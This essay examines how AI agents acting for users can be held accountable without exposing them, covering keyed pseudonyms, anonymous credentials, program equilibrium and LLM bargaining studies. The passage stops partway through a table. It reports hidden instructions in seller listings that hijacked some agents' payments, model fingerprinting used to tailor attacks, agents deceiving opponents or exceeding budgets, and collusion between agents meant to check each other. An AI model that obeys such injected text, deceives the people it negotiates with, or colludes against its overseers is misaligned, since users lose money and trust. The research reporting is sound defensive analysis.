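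Secrecy is also risky for those who rely on it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who disclose that they used AI in their work. Disclosure consistently reduced others' trust in them, but trust fell further when someone else exposed them. If this holds for agents, Operator X should consider how likely the airline is to find out. Amazon recognised Muse without an announcement, and a clerk who asks a follow-up question may well recognise Ana's agent too.

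## Can an agent be accountable without exposing its user?

When Ana's agent identifies itself to an airline to book her flight, its requests may also reveal facts about her that her browser never would. She has more reason to worry about that than about the airline knowing she is using an agent, which she may not mind.

### What agent traffic reveals

If Ana looks up fares herself, the airline sees which pages she opens and has to guess why, but her agent may state the reason. The delegation credential that South and colleagues propose contains the permissions a user has granted, the limits on them and information about the user. A sample request in IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), a draft protocol, includes a rule that caps a transaction at 50 and a field that links the agent to its user. Merchants want such details. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and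 Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*, their main concerns include whether an agent represents a customer they already know and what instructions that customer gave it.

Flanagan argues that agents' interactions can reveal what people want to accomplish, the constraints they face and the decisions they are willing to delegate. A browsing history contains little about delegation. Someone who lets an agent choose any hotel under €120 but insists on approving every medical appointment reveals a price limit and which of these decisions they will delegate.

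Flanagan worries most about services linking one person's activities, such as looking for affordable housing, managing an illness and finding a new contract without telling current clients. A service can know that it is dealing with an agent without knowing who the user is, but Flanagan fears that the information exchanged to establish trust in the agent will identify the user anyway.

Some designs for accountability depend on this kind of link. An architecture draft submitted to the IETF would anchor every agent in a "human identity root", so that others could see how its actions relate to a responsible person. Ramil and colleagues want to recognise the same agent across platforms that share no provider and don't trust one another. That would help an investigator, but if the agent works only for Ana, it would equally help anyone who wanted to profile her.

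The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, favours basing access on delegated permission rather than identity. It still wants each person who delegates to be able to assign a responsible party. But permissions can also reveal information about the user. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) would let a recipient check every hand-over in a chain, along with its conditions. This stops an agent from exceeding its authority, but the last company in the chain may be able to read conditions that Ana set for the first.

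### How ordinary details single somebody out

Leaving out Ana's name doesn't make her anonymous. In an invented example, 10 million people send agents to travel websites, and each request from Operator X's agents includes four facts that seem harmless.

| What the request states | Share of the remaining people who match | People left | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: Operator X | 1 in 50 | 200,000 | 5.6 |
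| Version: a test release | 3 in 100 | 6,000 | 5.1 |
| Region: Lisbon | 1 in 25 | 240 | 4.6 |
| Task type: travel with medical equipment | 1 in 200 | About 1 | 7.6 |

Each bit of information about a person halves the number of people who could match. Picking one person out of 10 million takes a little over 23 bits, and these four facts supply almost exactly 23. The task type supplies the most. If Operator X reported only "travel" as the task type, Ana would be one of 240 people.

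People can also be identified from a few details in real data. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got 63%.

A rare combination can also link visits to different websites. If a hotel's site receives the same four facts that evening, the hotel and the airline could compare records and infer that they are probably serving the same person. Hiding Ana's identifier would not help much if the agent kept sending the other details.

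### A different pseudonym for each website

An airline that wants to stop one customer from abusing its site needs to recognise that customer on the next visit, but it doesn't need a name, and it doesn't need an identifier that works anywhere else. Operator X could therefore give Ana a separate pseudonym for each website:

1. Operator X generates a long random key, K, and keeps it secret.
2. When Ana's agent visits a website, Operator X joins her customer number to the site's domain name and computes a keyed hash of the two, written HMAC(K, customer number + domain). A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length that nobody can feasibly turn back, and a keyed hash also needs the secret key.
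3. The agent sends the result, signed by Operator X, with its request.

The airline and a hotel might then receive pseudonyms like these (the values are made up):

| Customer and day | Website | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Monday | The airline | 7f3a91… |
| Ana, Friday | The airline | 7f3a91… |
| Ana, Friday | The hotel | c81e04… |
| Ben, Friday | The airline | 09d4b7… |

The airline can tell that Monday's visitor has come back on Friday. If that visitor keeps reserving seats and never pays, the airline can ban 7f3a91… and still serve Ben. The hotel knows Ana as c81e04…, and neither company can work out that the two strings refer to the same person, because neither has K.

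Operator X can link Ana's visits to different sites because it has both the key and the customer list. It also knows what she asked for and what her agent did on each site. A thief who stole the key and the list could link her visits too. A ban works only if Operator X is honest and careful, since it could secretly give a banned customer a new number or let the customer open a second account. To prevent second accounts, it would have to tie customer numbers to something hard to duplicate, such as a verified payment card.

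*User Agents* (2026), a note from the World Wide Web Consortium's architecture group, describes the duties of protection, honesty and loyalty that software owes the person it acts for on the web. Ana's agent seems to fit the description. But the consortium's members haven't endorsed the note, and even a loyal operator may have to keep records against its will. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The obligation ended that September. An operator can't be made to hand over a detailed log that it never created.

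If an operator hashed Ana's email address without a key, anyone who knew or guessed the address could compute the same string, even though it looks random. Every website would also receive the same string, so they could match their records directly. Adding the domain name to the input would make the strings differ, but the airline could still take a marketing list, hash each address with its own domain name and look for Ana's pseudonym among the results. One consumer graphics card can compute billions of ordinary hashes per second, so a list of a billion addresses would take about a second. The US Federal Trade Commission warned companies in 2024 that hashing doesn't make data anonymous.

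Even a well-made pseudonym stops helping once Ana gives two sites the same name or card number. The airline has to know who is flying, and most hotels ask for a guest's name. The pseudonym protects everything before that, including her searches and the sites where she looked but didn't buy.

### Cloudflare's Hashed User ID

A website, or a company that protects it, can also make pseudonyms from its own login records. In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Lee describes how Cloudflare hashes whatever a visitor enters in the username field to produce a Hashed User ID, which stays the same on that site and differs from site to site. Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username for this service. The site's owner can see which accounts are most active, notice one that logs in from several countries in a day, and block it. Attackers can change their network address with almost no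 effort, but repeatedly creating believable accounts takes more work.

Cloudflare's November position paper, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), applies this to agents, so a website can block one customer of a shared agent and still serve the rest.

The Hashed User ID protects Ana less than a pseudonym from Operator X would. It is created only after somebody logs in, when the airline already knows whose account it is. Its main privacy benefit is that her username doesn't appear in Cloudflare's records. Cloudflare still handles the username to hash it, and does so for many websites. Lee calls the IDs both hashed and encrypted, but doesn't mention a secret key. If there isn't one, somebody who obtained the records could test guessed usernames against them, just as with email addresses.

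Cloudflare bases its broader argument on the Intermediation Principle. As Rijo reports, the principle holds that an agent acting between a user and a site should not change their business relationship or anyone's security responsibilities. The site should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the user as if the user had visited directly. The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A scale suits the problem better than a choice between anonymous and named, because looking up a fare, buying a ticket and disputing a charge require different amounts of information.

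The principle should also limit what websites ask for. Anyone can look at fares in a browser without giving a name, so the airline has no better claim to Ana's name when her agent looks at them for her. Cloudflare accepted something close to this in an earlier post, *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). It found no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them, and said that both need anonymity. Cloudflare has formed a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take its ideas to standards bodies, but it hasn't named the members, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any of them represent users.

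### Proving that Ana can pay

Suppose the airline lets agents hold a seat for 24 hours before paying, but only for customers who can pay. To hold a seat for Ana, the airline only needs to know that her signed permission to spend, called a payment mandate, is valid and covers the €310 fare. It doesn't need her name unless she buys the ticket.

Ana's bank checks her account, then signs and issues a credential for her agent. The credential contains her name, the €400 limit, the purpose (flights), an expiry date and a secret number that only the agent's software holds.

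With simple selective disclosure, the bank combines each fact with a random value, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The agent sends the airline the facts it wants to reveal, along with their random values, and the airline checks them against the signed list. The airline sees the purpose and expiry date, but only a meaningless hash in place of Ana's name.

This method can reveal the €400 limit or hide it, but it can't show that the limit is at least €310 without revealing the exact figure. The bank's signature is also the same every time, so two airlines that compare signatures can tell that they have the same customer. The agent could avoid this by collecting a batch of separately signed copies and using each one once.

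Anonymous credentials solve both problems. The agent keeps the signature private and sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature from the bank, on an unexpired mandate for flights, with a limit of at least €310. It makes a new proof each time, and the proofs look unrelated. The airline learns that some customer of the bank has approved enough money, but not whether that customer has just promised the same money to another airline, because the proof doesn't reserve the money.

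If nobody can link the proofs, a ticket reseller could use one mandate to hold 200 seats. The airline can prevent this with rate limiting, for example by allowing each customer three holds per day. For each hold, the agent computes a tag from its secret number, the airline's name, the date and a counter that runs from one to three, and proves that it did so correctly without revealing the counter. The airline can't tell whether the three tags came from the same customer. A fourth hold that day would reuse a counter value and therefore repeat a tag, so the airline would reject it without learning who had tried.

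**Revocation.** If Ana cancels the mandate, the airline has to find out. The bank could publish a list of cancelled serial numbers, but if the agent showed its serial number each time, that number would identify Ana everywhere. The agent can instead prove that its hidden serial number isn't on the list, though this takes more computation. More simply, the bank could issue credentials that last an hour and stop renewing them once she cancels. A thief could then misuse a stolen credential for up to an hour.

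If Ana buys the seat, the airline will connect the hold with her name. Airlines whose seats she held and then let go will never learn who she was.

### Credentials already in use

A simpler system of this kind already works on a large scale. Privacy Pass, which the IETF has standardised, lets a visitor prove that they have passed an earlier check, such as solving a puzzle. An attester carries out the check, and an issuer signs tokens for the visitor. The visitor redeems a token at a website, which decides which issuers to trust. Cloudflare has supported the system since 2019 and reports handling billions of tokens a day, mostly for services that hide people's network addresses.

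The tokens are anonymous because the issuer signs them without seeing them. In a simplified version using RSA, a common signature method, the issuer publishes the numbers n and e and keeps a third number, d, secret. Ana's software picks two random numbers, m, which it needs signed, and r. It computes m × rᵉ and sends the result to the issuer, which raises it to the power d and returns mᵈ × r. (All the arithmetic is modulo n, and the issuer chooses the keys so that raising r to the power e and then d gives r again.) Ana's software divides by r, which leaves mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When she later spends the token, the issuer can't tell which customer received it, because it had not seen m before.

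Cloudflare describes several limits. If a website's visitor has 100 tokens and misbehaves after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Each token works only once, so a busy agent has to keep fetching more. Websites also can't connect a token with the check behind it, so they can't tell an issuer that its checks are poor. This makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

Cloudflare is helping to develop two successors. Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC) use tags like those in the seat example, so an agent can contact the issuer once and then present its credential many times. In ARC's current form, whoever checks a credential needs the issuer's secret key, so it would suit an airline that issues its own credentials better than a bank whose customers deal with hundreds of airlines. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid balance. The agent spends credits and receives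 a new token for the remainder, and a website can return fewer credits to a client that has behaved badly. The agent could show a good history with the site without revealing which past visitor it is.

The cryptography hides only what passes through it. Cloudflare points out that websites can still link visits to one another through network addresses, cookies, accounts and timing. Visits by an agent on Operator X's servers are harder to link by network address, because thousands of other customers' requests come from the same addresses.

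### Personhood credentials

Payment mandates don't stop someone with many bank cards from posing as many customers. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. The holder would have a different pseudonym at every service, and the services and the issuer couldn't link those pseudonyms even by working together. This would protect privacy better than Operator X's keyed hash, because no company would have a key that connects all the pseudonyms.

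The paper suggests that people could use these credentials to vouch for their agents. If the airline allows one cheap seat per person, a reseller with 200 agents and one credential would have only one pseudonym at the airline, so it would get only one seat. Ana's agent would get its own seat, even if she and the reseller both used Operator X.

The reseller could pay 199 other people to lend their credentials. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, discussed this problem in a 2023 essay on proof of personhood, along with the risks that such systems would leak data, exclude people or give one organisation too much power. A service could ask credential holders to prove their presence again from time to time, for instance with a face scan, but that would inconvenience people who use an agent because they don't want to be present.

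Adler and colleagues recognise many of these dangers and recommend having several issuers so that none becomes too powerful. However, this weakens the limit of one credential per person. If there were five issuers that didn't compare lists, a determined person could obtain five credentials. This may be acceptable for cheap airline seats, since five is far fewer than 200, but it would not be for an online election.

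Another objection is that a website often has little use for knowing whether a client is human. Cloudflare argues that the client's behavior is what matters, since sites want some bots and don't want some humans. Personhood credentials are valuable where fairness depends on counting people, as with votes, free trials or rationed seats. They are much less valuable for keeping out heavy traffic or fraud, which real people also commit.

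### Bans, logs and issuers

Unlinkable credentials make it hard to ban anyone. Suppose Ben's agent posts hundreds of fake reviews on the airline's site, using a fresh anonymous proof each time. The airline can reject his next proof only if something connects it to the last one. Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties, decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, and that no widely used system combines anonymity and accountability for the same party. A per-site pseudonym gives up some anonymity by letting the airline recognise Ben.

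Websites can keep some ability to ban users without being able to track them indefinitely. If Operator X adds the current month to the input of its keyed hash, the airline can recognise a customer for a month at most, and bans last no longer than that. Cryptographers have also designed credentials that let users prove they didn't open any of the sessions on a website's blocklist. With a 2007 scheme by Patrick Tsang and colleagues, the airline could ban Ben without being able to link his visits to one another. But each proof takes more computation as the blocklist grows, which is a serious drawback for a site that bans thousands of users. Somebody also still has to check who Ben is when he enrols, so that he can't get a new credential after a ban.

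Audit logs can undo all of these privacy protections. The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) says that no standard defines a permanent, portable record of which agent used which user's credential, for what operation, when, and through which chain of delegation. Such a record would be very useful if Ana disputed a charge, but it would also contain nearly everything that pseudonyms and anonymous proofs had hidden from the companies involved. If nobody can alter the record, Ana's data can't be deleted from it.

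Each company could instead log Ana under its own pseudonym, and an escrow holder could keep the key that links the pseudonyms until a court asks for it. Investigators could then reconstruct the chain of events, and a leak from one company would reveal less. But if two logs leaked, anyone could link her pseudonyms by matching a payment of €310 at 14:03:12 in one log to a booking at the same price and second in the other. Rounding the times and deleting entries after the period for disputes would reduce that risk but make some disputes harder to settle.

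Issuers gain power because they decide who can take part. A token that now means "solved a puzzle" could come to mean "owns a recent phone" or "has an Apple or Google account", which would exclude people with older devices or less common software. Cloudflare raises this concern about its own work and proposes a test: anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. It says the work should stop if access requires approval from certain manufacturers. Cloudflare also admits that nobody has yet worked out how to run an open system of issuers. It argues for going ahead because websites already restrict access using accounts and device fingerprints, which users can't easily see or refuse.

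Adding issuers isn't a complete solution, because the choice of issuer also reveals something about the user. The airline learns very little if Ana's credential comes from a bank with five million customers, but if it comes from a credit union with 300 members, the airline learns almost as much as it would from her operator, software version and region together. A dishonest issuer could also sign each customer's tokens with a different key, so that every token identified its owner. To guard against this, the agent has to check that it received the same public key as everyone else.

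## When does revealing abilities and decision rules help, and when is it exploited?

Credentials can hide who Ana is, but other companies may still learn which offers her agent accepts, how much it will pay and which model it runs on. This knowledge can make possible a deal that neither side would otherwise risk, but it can also let the other company take all the benefit.

### Programs that read each other's code

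Suppose Operator X and a rival travel company both collect fare data, and their agents can exchange it. Each agent can send accurate data or save effort by sending junk. The payoffs in the table come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), with Operator X's listed first.

| | Rival sends accurate data | Rival sends junk |
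|---|---|---|
| Operator X sends accurate data | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Operator X sends junk | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company scores one point more by sending junk, whatever the other does, so both send junk and each scores zero instead of two.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, modified the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Both companies could then submit this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, send accurate data. Otherwise, send junk." If they do, both programs send accurate data and each company gets two points. If Operator X submits anything else, the rival's program sends junk, and Operator X gets zero at best. Neither company can gain by changing only its own program, so Tennenholtz calls this pair of programs a program equilibrium.

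The payoffs are the same as before, but cooperation is now stable because Operator X can't change what its program does without changing the text that the rival's program reads.

The rule requires the two programs' code to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies would be unlikely to write identical code, and the first update by either would end the cooperation.

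*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) bases cooperation on proof instead of matching code. In the simplest version, a program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a sound system of logic has no proofs of false statements.

Two of these programs will cooperate when they meet, even though each one's decision depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this link, so by Löb's theorem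 it can also prove the statement, and both programs cooperate. The 2016 paper extended the result to programs that search only for proofs of limited length, as any real program must.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to do without proofs. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its choice. The small chance of cooperating immediately keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Their chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, with a program that cooperates. Each program before it copies that choice, so both companies send accurate data. Against an opponent that always sends junk, the program loses a point 5% of the time.

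Programs like this respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) therefore consider them much less brittle than Tennenholtz's rule.

### How much each side has to see

Real agents are harder to analyze than these programs. Ana's agent runs on a neural network with billions of numerical settings, and nobody can prove from them what it will do. Its developer may also refuse to share those settings. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

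Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs get only partial information about each other. They gave each of eight simple programs a signal about which of the eight it was facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the signal removed, from 0 to 1. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how sure a program had to be that it was facing one it would cooperate with.

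When programs had to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed to be only 50% sure could cooperate at 0.14, while those that needed certainty required full transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and the type of signal, but the results suggest that disclosure may achieve nothing until the other side learns enough to act on it.

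The paper also proves that disclosure is useless if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the original game. Operator X could publish a rule that its agent always sends accurate data, but if it can secretly change the agent's instructions, the rival has no more reason to cooperate than before. Tests don't solve this if the agent can recognise them, so Operator X would have to tie the published rule to the software it runs, for instance through hardware attestation.

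Customers may not want agents to cooperate. If two airlines' pricing agents could read each other's code, they could use the same methods to keep fares high, and Ana would pay more. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about this kind of collusion, especially between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Competing airlines therefore have a weaker claim to see each other's pricing rules than a regulator does.

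### Language models that read code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can use an opponent's code. It asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Programs that make random choices were harder for the models to predict.

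In a second experiment, agents running on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other, then rewrote them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints often, but they didn't do much better than the agents they played against.

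Being able to read each other's code didn't guarantee that agents would cooperate. The researchers simulated a population in which successful types of agent became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents could survive, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that just maximised their score replaced both.

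The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first version, and later versions relied more on how the opponent had played. If real agents behave similarly, a published rule may matter most when two agents first meet, before either has seen how the other behaves.

Agents can also benefit from disclosing their needs and abilities in ordinary conversation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask about prices and seating, and pay for an order. With ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models served customers better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking for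 features such as outdoor seating. When the search returned the three best matches, two of the models came close to the best possible result. Customers have to reveal what they need to get this benefit, but not how much they would pay.

### The price of a hotel room

Ana also needs a hotel room in Vienna. Her agent will pay up to €100, and the hotel's agent will accept €60 or more. These limits are called reserve prices. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, treats the reserve price as the main fact each side doesn't know about the other. Any price between the two limits leaves both sides better off, and the €40 gap is what they have to divide. If they know each other's limits and bargain equally well, a natural result is the midpoint, €80.

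Now suppose the hotel makes a single offer that Ana's agent can only accept or refuse. If the hotel knows Ana's limit, it can charge €100, or a cent less. Ana gets a room but none of the €40. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses the general problem. A party that sets the terms and knows the other's private information can make the offer just good enough for the other to accept.

If the hotel doesn't know Ana's limit, it has to guess. Suppose it believes customers' limits are spread evenly between €60 and €120. A higher price earns more from each sale but loses more customers.

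| Price | Profit if the customer accepts | Chance that the customer accepts | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | €20 | 2 in 3 | €13.33 |
| €90 | €30 | 1 in 2 | €15.00 |
| €100 | €40 | 1 in 3 | €13.33 |

The hotel does best by charging €90, so keeping her limit secret saves Ana €10.

Other customers lose from this secrecy. Someone who would pay up to €85 refuses the €90 offer, and the room may stay empty, although both sides would have been happy with €75. In this example, the hotel loses half its customers. Better bargaining can't always prevent such losses. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both sides' limits are private and the parties are free to misstate them, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade.

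### Revealing a limit on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study a way to get the benefit of disclosure without the exploitation. A party's program reveals a private fact only if the other party's program is committed to using it in an acceptable way. For the hotel room, it might work like this:

1. Ana's agent and the hotel's agent exchange the programs that will set the price. Neither program contains a reserve price.
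2. Each checks that the other's program will set the price halfway between the two limits and do nothing else with them.
3. If both checks succeed, the programs exchange the limits, with evidence that they are genuine.
4. The programs set the price at €80. If either check fails, neither side reveals anything, and they bargain as before.

The customer with a limit of €85 would now get a room for €72.50. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, programs like these can achieve every available gain without a mediator. They also extend earlier work on program equilibrium to show how to build such programs.

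Revealing decision rules helps only if each side can read the other's commitment and the commitment is binding. If the hotel could change its program after learning Ana's limit, it would charge her €100. The agreed division must also give each side at least as much as it could expect by refusing. A hotel that usually gets €90 from customers like Ana may not agree to €80, but it might accept a rule that gives it a larger share.

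The revealed facts must also be verifiable, which is probably the hardest condition for Ana to meet. If her word were enough, she could claim that her limit was €70 and the price would fall to €65. Her agent could show a signed spending limit, but she could have signed one below her real limit. Conditional disclosure works better for facts that can be checked independently, such as the amount on a supplier's invoice, the number of empty rooms or a bank balance.

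The hotel also learns Ana's limit. Even if it saw only the final price of €80, it could work out from its own limit and the formula that she would have paid €100. If its commitment covered only one booking, the hotel could use this on her next visit. To prevent that, the hotel's program would have to delete her limit, and Ana would need some way to check that no copy survived.

### When language models bargain

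Agents often don't bargain as well as economic theory assumes. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers gave the buyer one of five budgets, from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail, and allowed up to 30 rounds.

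They took negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, and replaced either the buyer or the seller with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, which would be roughly €3 to €6 on Ana's €310 flight. Weaker sellers earned 6.9% to 14.1% less. An agent that discloses its model therefore also reveals roughly how well it is likely to bargain.

The researchers instructed buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price towards the budget, even above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. The strongest models didn't pay more than the retail price, but the others sometimes did when they had a large budget.

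Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less in general and tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the most and least generous budgets. Ana might therefore get a better price by giving her agent a lower limit and letting it ask for more. But telling the agent its limit doesn't guarantee that it will stay within it. Qwen2.5-7B, the worst performer, accepted prices above its budget in 11.8% of cases, and even DeepSeek-R1 did so in 1.7%.

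Some of these models are now several generations old. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five newer models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously made an offer and sent a message. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers.

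The researchers varied who knew the other's reserve price and ran 80 trials for each model and condition. The table shows the buyer's average share of the available gain.

| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows the other's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% |

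Buyers did better when only the seller knew the other side's limit, and sellers did better when only the buyer knew it, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. The better-informed agents often misled their opponents about their own limits, but this didn't get them better prices.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think agents bargained harder because they lacked information about the other side's limit. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with an offer beyond that limit. The informed agent had enough information to tell that a deal was possible, and it seemed to settle for reaching one.

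This may also explain why the buyers in the earlier experiment did so badly. They revealed their budget and then stopped bargaining, whereas these buyers kept pushing for a low price although the seller knew their limit. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, so this is only a guess. In the newer one, each model also bargained only against itself, and the agents knew that a deal was always possible within both limits.

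Ana shouldn't count on sellers staying this generous. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a seller. When it had access to the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't have access to the seller's, the price rose by between 35% and 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method. In the hotel example, 47% would be about €19. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit. The model also became less honest, although the researchers had rewarded only profit. A hotel chain that negotiates thousands of bookings a day would have good reason to train its agent this way.

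### Sellers that study their customers' agents

A seller can also profit from knowing how an agent makes choices. In Magentic Marketplace, the customers' agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. The first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, while the third rarely won. A hotel that knew this about Ana's agent could reply instantly with a mediocre offer and win the booking before a better hotel had replied.

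Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, some spread fears about competitors, and some included hidden instructions meant to override the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, though a strong version of the hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. Against GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden instructions often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

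Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may have different weaknesses. But as long as models differ this much, a dishonest seller can use a model's name to decide which trick to try.

### Security when the design is public

An attacker can use other published facts too. A tool list shows what a hijacked agent could do, such as make payments or read email. A set of rules shows which requests the agent will refuse and which it might accept. An attacker who knows the exact model can rent access to it and practise attacks without Operator X noticing the failed attempts.

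Security engineers tend to distrust secrecy about how a system works. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the equipment, so that only the key had to stay secret. Designs tend to leak and are expensive to replace, while keys are quick to change. A public design also lets honest outsiders find and report flaws.

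Many of the security mechanisms around an agent can meet this standard. Anyone can read how Web Bot Auth works, but an impostor can't sign a request without the operator's private key. If Ana's token permits one return ticket to Vienna, an attacker who knows every detail of her agent still can't use the token to buy ten.

The language model itself can't meet the standard set by Kerckhoffs's principle, because it has no key that would protect it from a persuasive or malicious web page. Operator X could hide the model's name and instructions, but an attacker who discovered them would find the same weaknesses. The principle is therefore a reason to rely on the permissions and spending limits around the model.

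Hiding the model's name may not work for long, because models have recognisable ways of answering. In 2024, Dario Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, a tool that could distinguish 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. An operator could make this harder by filtering the answers or using several models, and such a tool would need updating for each new model. But a determined attacker could probably still identify the model behind Ana's agent, while an honest customer is unlikely to try. Secrecy would then mostly keep the name from people who want to look up the model's safety tests.

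Secrecy can still delay attackers. If a researcher reports a flaw in one version of the agent's software, Operator X has good reason to fix it before announcing which version it runs. An attacker who has to find the flaw by trial and error may also set off an alarm. These are reasons to delay releasing some details, but they don't justify relying on secrecy permanently.

### What to publish

A useful test before disclosing a rule is whether it still works on people who know it. An airline that allows each customer three unpaid seat holds a day, and enforces this with anonymous credentials, can publish the limit because knowing it doesn't help a reseller get around it. But if the airline also investigates any account that makes more than 50 requests a minute, it should keep that threshold secret and change it from time to time, because a scraper that knew it could avoid investigation by making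 only 49.

| Fact | Who should know it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols and login methods | Everyone | Others need them to deal with the agent, and their security doesn't depend on secrecy |
| Hard limits that software enforces, such as "never pays without a signed mandate" | Everyone | They still work on people who know them, and an agent that breaks them is probably an impostor |
| The model's name | Everyone, in most cases | Attackers can often work it out, and customers can use it to look up test results |
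| Tools | Everyone for the services on offer; customers and auditors for internal tools | A full list shows an attacker what a hijacked agent could do |
| How the agent ranks offers | Everyone for the main criteria and any commissions; auditors for the exact formula | Ana needs to know whose interests the agent serves, but sellers could tailor bad offers to the formula |
| Reserve price | Nobody on the other side, except under a binding agreement | The other side can charge exactly that much |
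| Detection thresholds | Auditors | Fraudsters can stay just below them |

Some facts belong in two rows. Ana's €400 limit on her flight is a hard limit, which is safe to publish for security purposes. But it may also be the most she is willing to pay. Her agent can use selective disclosure to keep the amount private.

Secret thresholds can also harm honest customers. If the airline blocks Ana's agent for looking like a scraper, neither she nor Operator X can tell what triggered the block or how to avoid another. The airline could give them the general reason without revealing the threshold, and let them appeal to a person. An auditor who knows the threshold could check how often it blocks honest customers like Ana.

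## Can disclosure work when dishonest agents stay silent?

An operator whose agents often cause trouble has good reason to keep quiet about it, but silence doesn't always help. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that almost all sellers will disclose voluntarily if they can prove their claims and buyers assume the worst of any seller who makes none. Economists call this unravelling.

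Suppose five operators each make the same number of bookings with Ana's airline. Customers later dispute 1% of the first operator's bookings, 2% of the second's, and so on up to 5%. Each dispute costs the airline €300, so each percentage point adds €3 to the average cost of a booking, which the airline covers with a surcharge. An operator that proves its dispute rate pays a surcharge based on that rate. Silent operators all pay a surcharge based on their average rate.

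| Operators still silent | Their average dispute rate | Surcharge for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
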